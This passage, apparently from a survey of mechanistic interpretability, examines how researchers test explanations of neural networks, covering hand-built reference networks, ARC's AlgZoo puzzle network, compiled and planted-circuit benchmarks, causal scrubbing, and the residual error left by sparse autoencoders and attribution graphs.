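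The size of the approximation error matters, and so does how the researcher knows it. An error of 0.55% in the output weights is small overall, but by itself it doesn't guarantee a small error on any particular sum. This hardly matters for modular addition, because anybody can check all 12,769 sums. Nobody can check every input to a language model, so a mechanism read from its weights would need a limit on the error that holds for every input, which compact proofs are designed to provide. The limits derived by Yip and colleagues show how hard this is even for a one-layer network.

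A reading is also more convincing when it predicts something that the researcher didn't use to form it. The formulas for the 433 neurons are weak evidence of this kind, since Nanda and colleagues fitted them to the activations they were meant to explain. The pizza algorithm's failure on opposite numbers is much better evidence, because it follows from the geometry and was unlikely to be found by chance.

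In the original paper, Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network and tested them on copies saved earlier in training. They kept only those frequencies in each copy's logits and measured the loss. This restricted loss began to fall between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, before the network's ordinary performance on unseen sums improved. The mechanism was already forming while the network appeared to have only memorised, judging by its test answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and say they had no general way to predict when the jump in test performance would come.

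## Building a network by hand for comparison

Researchers who think they know how a network works can turn their account into a new set of weights and run it. Even if the new network does the same job, the trained one may work differently.

The counting and comparing networks show what is wrong with that conclusion, because they compute the same answers in different ways. A researcher studying a trained copy of the counting network could build the comparing network, find that it gives the right answer on all four inputs, and be wrong about what every unit in the trained network does.

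A hand-built network, or reference construction, is still a useful check because it can fail. If a researcher builds the network exactly as the explanation describes and it can't do the task, the explanation is missing something. Building the network can reveal gaps that are easy to miss when a written explanation uses a word like "detects", because the researcher has to choose a number for every weight.

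### Curve detectors in an image model

InceptionV1 is a network that sorts photographs into categories. One of its early layers has ten neurons that respond to curves, each most strongly at a different orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tested these neurons in several ways. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them, and the labels agreed well with its activations. The researchers also drew artificial curves, varying their orientation and radius. The most effective drawings raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary images.

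*Curve Circuits* (2021), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, examines how the network produces its curve detectors. Edge filters near the input feed line detectors, which feed simple early curve detectors and then the full ones. The researchers set the weights of a blank network according to this account. In his 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Chris Olah, who worked on the project, describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. He offered it as one answer to how the team knew they weren't fooling themselves.

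The team then showed both networks the same kind of drawn curves, with a range of radii and orientations, and compared the activations. They report that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones". In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues had already written that the hand-set weights "significantly mimic" the originals. Neither phrase gives the size of the remaining differences.

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), the philosopher Rabiza (2024) draws a stronger conclusion from the resemblance, that the account "accurately reflects the mechanistic organization" of the trained circuit. This may be true, but the resemblance can't establish it, because a network with different wiring could respond to the same curves in much the same way. The better evidence is that the researchers read the main steps from InceptionV1's weights before they built anything. The construction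 then showed that those steps are enough to make a curve detector. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand, and a construction that works without copying those weights shows only that curve detection is possible without them.

Reproducing the trained neurons' quirks would be a harder test. For example, the neurons respond to small lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues list several possible reasons for this "combing", including that it is a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector. If a hand-built network showed combing that nobody had planned, that would support the account much more strongly than a response to curves, which the builders were aiming for.

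A hand-built network also includes only the parts its builder knows about. The ten neurons leave two large gaps in the range of orientations, which Cammarata and colleagues attributed partly to other neurons that respond to curves at two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that single neurons don't show clearly, and reports more curve detectors that fill gaps in the family. A hand-built network could match the original ten neurons perfectly and still lack these detectors.

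Olah didn't treat the construction as proof of full understanding. The same slides say that no one at the time understood any non-trivial neural network, and they present completely understanding just one as a challenge.

### Finding the second-largest number

Six years later, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a much smaller network that it could improve on by hand but could not explain. The network comes from *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of tiny trained models, released in January 2026. It takes ten numbers, one at a time, and outputs the position of the second-largest. On numbers drawn at random from a bell curve centred on 0, it is right 95.3% of the time.

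The network is recurrent, meaning it applies the same weights at every step and carries its results forward. It has 16 hidden neurons. At each step, every neuron computes a weighted sum of all 16 previous values and the new number, then applies ReLU. After the tenth number, a final set of weights converts the 16 values into ten scores, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The network has 432 weights in all, with 16 for the input, 256 between the neurons and 160 for the output.

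ARC began by rescaling the neurons, which makes the weights easier to read without changing the answers. Neurons 2 and 4 then turned out to be nearly cut off from the other 14, which have almost no influence on them. If *x* is the new number, and *N*₂ and *N*₄ are the two neurons' previous values, their new values are approximately

new *N*₂ = ReLU(*N*₂ + *N*₄)
new *N*₄ = ReLU(*x* − *N*₂ − *N*₄).

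To see what these compute, let *M* be the largest of 0 and all the numbers read so far, and suppose *N*₂ + *N*₄ = *M*. This is true at the start, when everything is 0. The new *N*₂ is then *M*, because *M* is never negative and so ReLU doesn't change it. The new *N*₄ is ReLU(*x* − *M*). For any two numbers, ReLU(*a* − *b*) = max(*a*, *b*) − *b*, since both sides equal *a* − *b* when *a* is larger and 0 when it isn't. So the new *N*₄ is max(*x*, *M*) − *M*, and the two new values add up to max(*x*, *M*), which is the value of *M* once *x* is included. So if the equation holds before a step, it also holds after it.

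Neuron 2 stores the record from before the latest number arrived, and neuron 4 stores the amount by which the latest number exceeded it.

Three more neurons build on these two:

new *N*₇ = ReLU(*N*₂ + *N*₄ − *x*)
new *N*₆ = ReLU(*N*₂ − *x*)
new *N*₁ = ReLU(*N*₂ + *N*₄ + *N*₆ − *N*₇ − *x*).

The table follows all five through an invented sequence, cut to four numbers.

| Number read | *N*₂ | *N*₄ | *N*₇ | *N*₆ | *N*₁ |
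|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In the last row, neuron 7 gives the distance from the latest number, 0.4, up to the largest, 1.2. Neuron 6 leaves out the third number, 0.9, but gives the same distance because 0.9 isn't the largest. Neuron 1 leaves out the second number, 1.2, so its value drops to 0.5, the distance from 0.4 up to 0.9. Comparing the three neurons shows that the second number is the largest and that the next largest is 0.9.

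ARC calls these quantities leave-one-out maxima. By extending the pattern, its researchers set the weights of a new network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons that compute all ten leave-one-out maxima. This network is right 99% of the time. They nevertheless call their explanation of the trained network incomplete, for three reasons:

- They read five neurons whose connections are mostly close to zero. Most of the other 11 have many substantial connections and don't separate so neatly.
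- They can't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one.
- They treated approximate weights as exact, and the resulting errors matter more as the neurons become more complicated.

If the 0.5 and the 0.9 in the example swap places, the runner-up moves from third position to first, but every value in the last row stays the same. The five neurons therefore don't distinguish the two sequences, so something else in the trained network must encode the runner-up's position.

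The two networks also differ in accuracy. The trained network is wrong on 4.7% of sequences and the hand-built one on about 1%, so on at least about 3.7% of sequences the hand-built network is right and the trained one is wrong. The higher accuracy is an engineering improvement, but it counts against the hand-built network as an explanation, because an explanation of the trained network should also account for its mistakes.

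The hand-built network's own mistakes may occur because its maxima start from 0, as in the formulas above, and so carry no information about a negative runner-up. The runner-up is negative when at most one of the ten numbers is positive, which has a probability of 11 in 1,024, or about 1.1%. ARC doesn't give this explanation, but the probability roughly matches the hand-built network's error rate. The trained network makes more than four times as many mistakes, so most of them must have another cause.

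ARC also built improved versions of two smaller networks for the same task. For a 32-parameter network that picks the second-largest of three numbers, accuracy rose from 98.5% to 99.99%. For a 10-parameter network that handles two numbers, it reached 100%. ARC says it fully understands the 10-parameter network and more or less understands the 32-parameter one. So its researchers could build a better network in all three cases, whether or not they understood the trained one.

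Different training runs can also lead to different mechanisms. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) studied thousands of recurrent networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks. They found that networks that perform equally well can have dramatically different internal solutions, so a single hand-built network can't share a mechanism with all of them. ARC's collection includes five more networks of the same shape as the 432-parameter one. ARC's researchers expect them to be fairly similar but haven't analysed them.

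### What readers found in the same network

ARC challenged readers to deduce the trained network's accuracy from its weights, rather than asking for another construction. The estimate had to be at least as precise as one made by running the network on random examples using the same amount of computation. Two readers posted attempts in the comments on *AlgZoo*.

The first looked at neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. At each step, the sum that one of these neurons receives from the other neurons is close to

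*a*(δ) × *M* + *b*(δ) × max(*S*, 0),

where *M* is the largest number so far, *S* is the second-largest and δ is how many steps ago the largest one arrived. Each neuron has its own *a* and *b*, which change with δ in regular patterns. The formula fits the activations with an R² of 0.992, although the figure falls to about 0.95 on some subsets.

ARC's reading of neurons 1, 6 and 7 is a special case of this formula. For neuron 6, *a* would be 1 and *b* would be 0, unless the latest number is the largest, in which case *a* would be 0 and *b* would be 1. For neuron 1, the same swap would happen when the largest number arrived one step before the latest. The good fit is therefore partly expected from ARC's reading, but it also covers a fourth neuron.

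The reader still called it "far from a complete explanation by your standards". They had only a partial idea of how the weights produce this behaviour, had not examined ten of the other neurons, and didn't know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number. The swapped sequence exposes that last gap. The fit also shares a weakness with the formulas that Nanda and colleagues fitted to 433 neurons in their modular addition network, because it describes the activations it was fitted to.

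The second reader, Martin Keane, found that almost every ablation hurt accuracy badly, which suggests that the network uses all of its neurons. When Keane set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, the network got every answer right, and its behaviour was much easier to follow. The hidden values trace a spiral over time, and the output weights convert the angle reached on the spiral into a position. An adjustment about a quarter of the size separates sequences in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does.

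Someone asked in a reply whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy. To do so, Keane would have to "deduce correlations from the weights, rather than just observe them empirically". A correlation measured on examples already contains the answer Keane would be trying to derive.

If the network is always right when only the two largest numbers are present, its 4.7% error rate must come from the other eight. Keane's simplification leaves those eight out, so it also cannot explain the network's accuracy.

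In response, Keane worked out which neurons are active at each step, depending on where the two largest numbers fall. Once the neurons that ReLU has switched off are known, the rest of the computation is only multiplication and addition, so all the later steps can be combined into one table of weights for each pair of positions. These tables are fairly simple. When the largest number comes first, three patterns explain 94–98% of the variation in the logits, and when it comes second, one pattern explains 87–93%. This approach is closer to what ARC wanted because it uses the weights directly, but Keane wasn't sure it followed the brief, and the comment includes no estimate of accuracy.

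Nobody appears to have met the challenge since. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk about these networks on August 31, Hilton (2026) still described the target as surprisingly difficult and announced no solution. The nearest success is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which reports deductive estimates that beat sampling, but for wide networks with random weights, where there is no trained mechanism to account for.

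### Networks that come with an answer key

Nobody knows the true mechanism of the 432-parameter network, so readers can't check the mechanisms they propose against it. Researchers have therefore built networks whose mechanisms they know in advance.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things that attention heads and MLP layers can do. Example programs count how often each token occurs, sort a sequence and check that brackets match. The compiler stores each variable of the program in its own part of the network's activations, so anyone can look up which component computes each one.

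Researchers can use a compiled network to check how accurately a method finds circuits. They run the method, compare the circuit it finds with the program the network was compiled from, and count the parts it missed and the parts it wrongly included. Even in a compiled network, the correct circuit depends partly on the question being asked. In the compiled transformer that Miller and colleagues tested, the choice of ablation changed which connections belonged in the circuit.

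Researchers could also use compiled networks to test the argument from construction. They could compile two programs that do the same task using different algorithms, give colleagues one of the networks, and see which checks identify the program it was compiled from. Building a network with the same outputs could not identify the program, because a network compiled from either one would have those outputs.

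A method may succeed on compiled networks because their weights are unusually tidy, and then fail on trained ones. In a compiled network, most weights are zero, each variable is stored separately, and each component has only one function. GPT-2, by contrast, has backup heads and neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

*InterpBench*, by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), plants a known circuit in a network during training to make the test more realistic. The researchers decide which component should carry which variable of a program. They then copy a component's activity from a run on one input into a run on another, and train the network to change its answer as the program would if that variable had changed. They do the same with components outside the planned circuit, but penalise any effect on the answer. The resulting network's weights look more like ordinary trained ones.

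One of their networks does a version of the indirect object task. Mueller and colleagues used a planted circuit of this kind in the test where patching connections individually did worse than chance.

If a method can't find a planted circuit, it has a problem or at least needs more examples. But finding a planted circuit is easier than finding a circuit in an ordinarily trained network. The training penalises components outside the planted circuit for affecting the answer, which removes the kind of redundancy that made the original indirect object circuit so hard to complete. People also write the planted programs, so the mechanisms are ones somebody has already thought of. Few programmers who wanted to add numbers on a clock face would have come up with the pizza algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues found only by studying trained networks.

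### A puzzle with two solutions

Knowing what a network was trained to compute is a weaker check on an explanation than having built the network by hand, because training may reach the target by any route. In February 2023, Stephen Casper published two puzzles in which solvers had to work out the secret rule behind a trained network's labels. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first, which used an image network.

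The second used a transformer that reads two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, each from 0 to 112, and gives the pair one of two labels. With *x* as the row and *y* as the column, the labels form a grid of red and blue squares. The secret rule combines two curved boundaries and a straight one with a term that rounds *x*^1.5 down and takes the remainder after division by 8. This term shifts each row by an amount that varies irregularly between rows.

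Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't recover the rule. They argued that nobody could reasonably do so from this network, which seemed to label each point by interpolating from nearby ones. Casper found their case strong and marked the puzzle "solved", with an asterisk. The rule makes their argument plausible, because a network can learn a separate shift for each of 113 rows without having a part that computes *x*^1.5.

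Later that year, another solver disagreed about the mechanism, arguing in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* that the network does have a coherent algorithm. Every row of the grid follows one of six patterns: all red, all blue, or switching between red and blue once or twice. The solver proposed that the network stores a pattern for each value of *x* and builds it from simpler pieces, such as "paint the right part of the row blue", while *y* determines which side of a boundary the point is on.

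The solver picked four of the 1,024 neurons in the network's MLP layer, and adding up their contributions reproduces the network's answer on 98.7% of points. But the four do badly on rows with two changes of colour, where the algorithm has the most work to do. The attention heads also seem to treat the two numbers differently. A classifier trained on the activations after the attention layer recovers *x* every time but *y* only 78% of the time, which fits the idea that the network represents the row exactly and the boundaries only roughly.

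As an independent check, the solver built a transformer by hand using a similar mechanism, and it matched the secret rule perfectly. The trained network makes no mistakes on rows of a single colour, but it makes some on rows with one change and tends to make more on rows with two. The hand-built transformer also used a slightly different set of pieces from those in the explanation. It therefore shows that a transformer can follow the rule by colouring rows, but it reproduces the rule more closely than it reproduces the trained network.

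The solver admitted, "I could have come up with a plausible algorithm that wasn't actually correct." They added that if their account is right and the earlier one is wrong, causal scrubbing, which had supported the earlier account, did not reveal the error. In the discussion that followed, Casper called the case for the new structure compelling and noted how different the two accounts were. The solver later suggested that both could be partly right, with the network storing a pattern for each row but finding the boundaries by interpolation.

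Knowing the rule doesn't settle this dispute, because both accounts are about how the network approximates it. More recent puzzles often make the task public and hide only the algorithm. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, for example, offers small trained networks that count the distinct symbols in a sequence or find the largest number in a list. Since solvers already know the task, they learn very little about the trained network by hand-building one that gives correct answers.

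The solver of Casper's second puzzle also suggested a more demanding use for a construction: replacing a component of the trained network with a hand-made one. The rest of the network would have to work with the replacement's output, so the replacement would have to match the original in the form of its signals as well as in the final answer. The solver acknowledged that even a successful swap could mislead if the original component did several jobs and the replacement reproduced only one.

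## Measuring what the explanation leaves out

Almost every explanation leaves out part of what a network does. This part is the residual, and many researchers stop when it is small. To judge its size they need a scale, and the usual one is loss recovered. The researcher runs the network using only what the explanation says matters, measures the loss, and compares it with the loss of a deliberately damaged baseline:

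loss recovered = (*L*(baseline) − *L*(explanation)) / (*L*(baseline) − *L*(network)).

As with faithfulness scores, 0% is no better than the baseline, 100% matches the full network, and values outside that range are possible.

The researcher's choice of baseline can affect the score more than the quality of the explanation does. Suppose a language model's loss rises from 3.0 to 3.3 when the model can use only what the explanation covers.

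| Invented baseline | Baseline's loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Set a whole layer's activations to zero | 13.0 | 97% |
| Set them to their average | 5.0 | 85% |
| Scramble only the heads under study | 3.5 | 40% |

The explanation is the same in every row, and it always adds 0.3 to the loss.

### Testing a hypothesis by swapping activations

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes a general way to measure the explanation's loss, the middle term of the formula. A hypothesis about a network specifies what information each part carries, which implies that some activations are interchangeable. If a head only detects whether a sentence is a question, its activation on one question should work as well as its activation on any other. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run, and measures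 the resulting loss.

Redwood Research illustrates the method with a network that reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks the second number, and part D checks whether either condition holds. Part C and the third number are supposed to be irrelevant. One round of the test could go like this:

1. Pick a reference input, say (5, 2, 9), and keep its correct answer for scoring. D should come out as "yes".
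2. Pick another input at random for which D should also be "yes", say (1, 8, 2).
3. For A, pick an input that agrees with (1, 8, 2) on A's check, such as (2, 6, 4), since neither first number is greater than 3. For B, pick one that agrees on B's check, such as (7, 9, 1).
4. Give A only the 2 from its input, and take the other two numbers from a random input, because the hypothesis says A ignores them. Do the same for B with the 9. Run C on a random input.
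5. Compute the network's output from these pieces and score it against the correct answer for (5, 2, 9).

The researcher repeats this many times and averages the loss. No part of the network has processed the reference input, but if the hypothesis is right, A still indicates "no", B indicates "yes", and the output is correct. If C does matter, its random input will sometimes make the output wrong, and the average loss will rise.

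Researchers swap in activations from other real inputs because they are testing the claim that a part carries no relevant information about the current input. Even if that claim is true, the network may need the part to produce its usual range of values, and replacing its activations with zeros or averages would remove that range.

A hypothesis that explains very little can still do well on this test. For example, the hypothesis that every detail of the network matters permits no harmful swaps, so it recovers 100% of the loss without explaining anything. The test also checks only whether inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis are equivalent in the network. Redwood Research says this is too weak to eliminate every wrong hypothesis.

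### A network that checks brackets

The team first tried the method on a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. Based on earlier work, they thought that two heads check whether the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones, and that a third checks that the nesting depth never goes negative, meaning that every bracket has a partner on the correct side. As a baseline, they shuffled the network's outputs among the strings, which raised the loss from 0.0003 to 4.30.

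| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare the counts and a third checks the depth | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| In addition, the two heads rely on an earlier head that computes the share of opening brackets | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Instead, the third head combines separate depth checks at every position | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
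| Both additions together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The team found the missing check on the first bracket by plotting what the heads contributed to the answer. They would not have known from the 88% score that anything was missing, because strings that fail one check often fail another. A slightly wrong description can therefore score nearly as well as the right one.

The later scores are lower mainly because the hypotheses are more specific and so allow more swaps. The last hypothesis specifies much more about the network than the second does, so the second's 93% recovery is not enough reason to prefer it. But the scores don't always separate good claims from bad ones. When the researchers gave the two counting heads random information from the earlier head they supposedly rely on, the network still recovered 84% of the loss, only four points less than with the right information.

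The results look much worse against a different baseline. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always put the chance of balance at 26% would have a loss of about 0.57. Against that baseline, the first hypothesis recovers 9% of the loss, the second recovers 48%, and the last scores −113%. The researchers later acknowledged that they probably should have included this comparison. They still considered the last hypothesis meaningful because the network is extremely confident, so every swap that flips its answer adds a lot of loss, while the constant program never makes a confident mistake. Accuracy gives their view some support, since the last hypothesis gets 82% of strings right, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

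### How induction heads look back

A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tests a well-known account of how language models continue repeated text. If "Dursley" has already appeared, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", an induction head makes "ley" more likely after the next "urs". In the standard account, a head in the first layer labels each token with the one before it. At the second "urs", the induction head searches for a token labelled "urs", finds "ley" and copies it.

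An attention head does this with three quantities. The query represents what the head should match, the keys represent what each earlier position contains for the query to be compared against, and the values are what the head copies. The first hypothesis was that queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, and that keys depend only on the previous-token head.

The researchers tested this in a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, using text that ended in tokens after which induction is especially helpful. For the baseline, they ran the two induction heads on unrelated text and the rest of the model on the original text. This raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, so the scores are fractions of a difference of only 0.053.

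| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treat three of these heads as attending only to the current token, for queries only | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

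The standard account failed badly, and the narrow baseline made that obvious. The account's loss works out to about 0.194, so it would have scored 98% against a baseline loss of 2.

The improvements also show what the earlier explanations left out. For example, induction heads match on more than one preceding token and use information from several first-layer heads. Three of those first-layer heads often attend to earlier copies of the current word. The last hypothesis works because this gives much the same output as attending to the current word itself. The researchers went on to that hypothesis after reaching 91% because the higher score came partly from leaving heads alone without claiming anything about what they do.

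About half of the gap was mechanism that the standard account had omitted. Nobody identified what makes up the remaining 14%.

### The cost of an autoencoder's errors

In large language models, much of the debate about residuals concerns sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder rebuilds an activation *x* as *x̂*, and the difference *x* − *x̂* is its error. The reconstruction error is the squared length of that difference, usually given as a share of the variance in the activations. To see how the error affects the model, researchers replace *x* with *x̂*, run the rest of the model, and measure the loss.

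Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced GPT-4's activations at one point in the model with the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features. Compared with setting those activations to zero, the reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the loss. But zeroing them does so much damage that even a very poor reconstruction would score well. The team therefore also estimated how much computing power it would take to train a language model from scratch to the same loss, and found that it was 10% of what GPT-4's training had used.

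The two figures are compatible because loss falls very slowly as training compute grows. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2, and zeroing the activations raises it by 11. An autoencoder that adds 0.2 to the loss then recovers 1 − 0.2/11, or 98.2%, of that increase, but leaves the model with the same loss as one trained on a tenth of the compute.

This figure comes from replacing the activations at a single layer, about five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. An explanation of the whole model would need good reconstructions in many places, and their errors could add up.

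### What the error contains

A larger dictionary leaves a smaller error, but the error may never reach zero. Gao and colleagues found that a curve with a constant term fitted their results much better than one that falls to zero. They hadn't expected this, and suggested that the activations might contain unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes their check on pure random noise, where the error fell with dictionary size at an exponent of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2 small. At those rates, a dictionary ten times as large cuts the error by about 9% on noise and 45% on real activations.

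In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error left by autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried to predict the error from the original activation with a linear formula, which multiplies the activation by a fixed table of numbers. This shouldn't work if the error is only noise, but the formula typically predicted about half of the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the autoencoder. Predictions of the error's size alone were more accurate, at 70% to 95%.

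A missing feature would produce this kind of predictability. If the dictionary has no entry for legal Latin, for example, that feature's contribution to the activation becomes part of the error, and a linear formula can largely recover it. Engels and colleagues therefore suspect that the features still to be learned are in the linear part of the error. The rest, which they call nonlinear error, seems to be different, though the measured differences are modest. When they trained new autoencoders on each part separately, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable.

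As dictionaries grow, the linear part of the error shrinks. When the number of active features was held fixed, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers across dictionaries of very different sizes, and fell a little in other layers. A slower, more careful method of choosing active features from the same dictionary lowered the total error by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

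For one layer of the larger Gemma model, the fitted share of variance left unexplained by a dictionary of *d* features is

0.186 + 2.708 × *d*^−0.317.

This gives 31% for a dictionary of about 16,000 features and 22% for one of about a million. The curve levels off at 18.6% when extrapolated beyond the dictionaries anyone trained, though a different kind of autoencoder might do better.

Specialised autoencoders provide some support for the idea that the linear part of the error consists of unlearned features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text only. Their errors were smaller than those of general-purpose autoencoders and harder to predict linearly. The general-purpose autoencoders had apparently used their capacity on other subjects and left learnable medical features in the error.

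### Why a small error can still mislead

An explanation with no error can still use the wrong features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that are all multiples of a single direction **v**. An autoencoder could store only **v**, or it could store two directions tilted away from **v** on opposite sides, which add up to a multiple of **v** when both are active. The tilt can be any size and in any plane that contains **v**, so infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, and two of them can have almost nothing in common.

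For example, if both directions are tilted by 80 degrees, most of what they add cancels out, so each has to be active at 2.9 times the size of the original activation. Ablating one of them leaves an error 2.9 times as large as the activation, and a researcher might conclude that the feature is extremely important when it is only half of a cancelling pair.

The same thing can happen in less artificial data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known directions and trained dictionaries of the same size on them. Two common kinds of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 directions had a close match in the dictionary. When some features were much more frequent than others, as they probably are in language, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance and matched 7–9% of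 the directions.

Variance is also a poor guide to what the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split activations representing a concept into a small component, chosen for its effect on the model's words, and a remainder. The small component held only 6–7% of the variance. When they replaced it with another concept's, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder. Nobody appears to have replicated the result, but it shows that a residual with a few per cent of the variance could in principle contain most of what matters for a behaviour. Conversely, Braun and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary that devoted 593 features to a direction with very high variance and no effect on behaviour after the first token.

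### Error nodes in Anthropic's attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, include the residual as a separate part of the explanation. Each graph traces how a model arrived at its output on one prompt. To build a graph, the researchers replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLPs using a few active features at a time. Each feature takes the activations at one layer as input and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

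The transcoder's imitation is imperfect, so the researchers add an error node at every layer and token position, which contains whatever the transcoder got wrong there. With these nodes, the replacement model's output on the chosen prompt is identical to the original's. This match is not evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes guarantee it however bad the transcoder is, just as the hypothesis that everything matters is guaranteed a perfect score in causal scrubbing. On other prompts, or without the error nodes, the outputs may differ.

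The replacement score is a more informative measure. It weights the paths through the graph to estimate how much of the influence on the output passes through features people can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported a score of 0.61 for an 18-layer model and a transcoder with 10 million features, so 39% of the weighted influence passed through error nodes. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total number of features, scored 0.37.

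The graphs also hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values, so they can show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. Neither the error nodes nor the score reflects this omission. In a task such as choosing between Mary and John, where the answer depends largely on which name the name movers attend to, a graph with no error would still lack a central part of the mechanism.

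In Anthropic's case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they described this figure as their own judgement and hard to quantify. The figure is still useful because readers can't tell from a collection of successful cases how many attempts failed.

Published figures for what these methods leave out measure different things, as the survey points out, and can't be compared directly.

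| What the figure measures | Model | Share left out |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in one layer's activations | Claude 3 Sonnet | At most 35% |
| The same, extrapolated to an unlimited dictionary | Gemma 2 9B | 18.6% |
| Weighted influence through error nodes | An 18-layer Anthropic model | 39% |
| Prompts without satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About three-quarters |

Error nodes can also contribute more to a model's behaviour than the features in the same circuit. Marks and colleagues (2025) included them in circuits built from autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. About 100 features explained most of the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, but the circuits the researchers interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Removing certain error nodes severely disrupted the model.

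### Training networks that are easier to explain

Researchers can also reduce the residual by changing the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so the model is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

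The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15. On the usual definition of loss, this means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Guessing between the two answers would give a loss of 0.69. They fixed each pruned part at its average activation over ordinary Python code. This is a harder test than the one for the Mary and John circuit, which used averages from sentences with the same template.

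A fixed target makes the stopping rule explicit and lets researchers compare circuit sizes fairly. At any target, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with a similar training loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the circuit's task.

The researcher still chooses the target loss. If the full model reaches a loss of 0.01 on some task, pruning to 0.15 discards whatever produced the lower loss, and the researcher never has to explain it. Gao and colleagues could make their circuits as accurate as they liked by keeping more connections, so the researcher decides how large a residual to accept. Pruning also aims for a circuit that does the task well, not one that reproduces the full model's answers, including its mistakes.

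The team read three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron-like channel detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head then finds the mark and copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit's central components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so the explanation leaves out most of their connections.

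The circuit that tracks nested lists gave the best evidence. It estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If that is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model continue a nested list as if it were not nested. Both the unpruned model and dense models of similar ability failed in this way. The researchers had not used these failures to find the circuit.

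*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) follows up by trying to explain single weights, including in one of OpenAI's sparse coding models. A substantial share of the nonzero weights passed its interpretability tests, far more than in dense models. The paper also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, which makes the total much higher, so the share of nonzero weights that passed is more informative.

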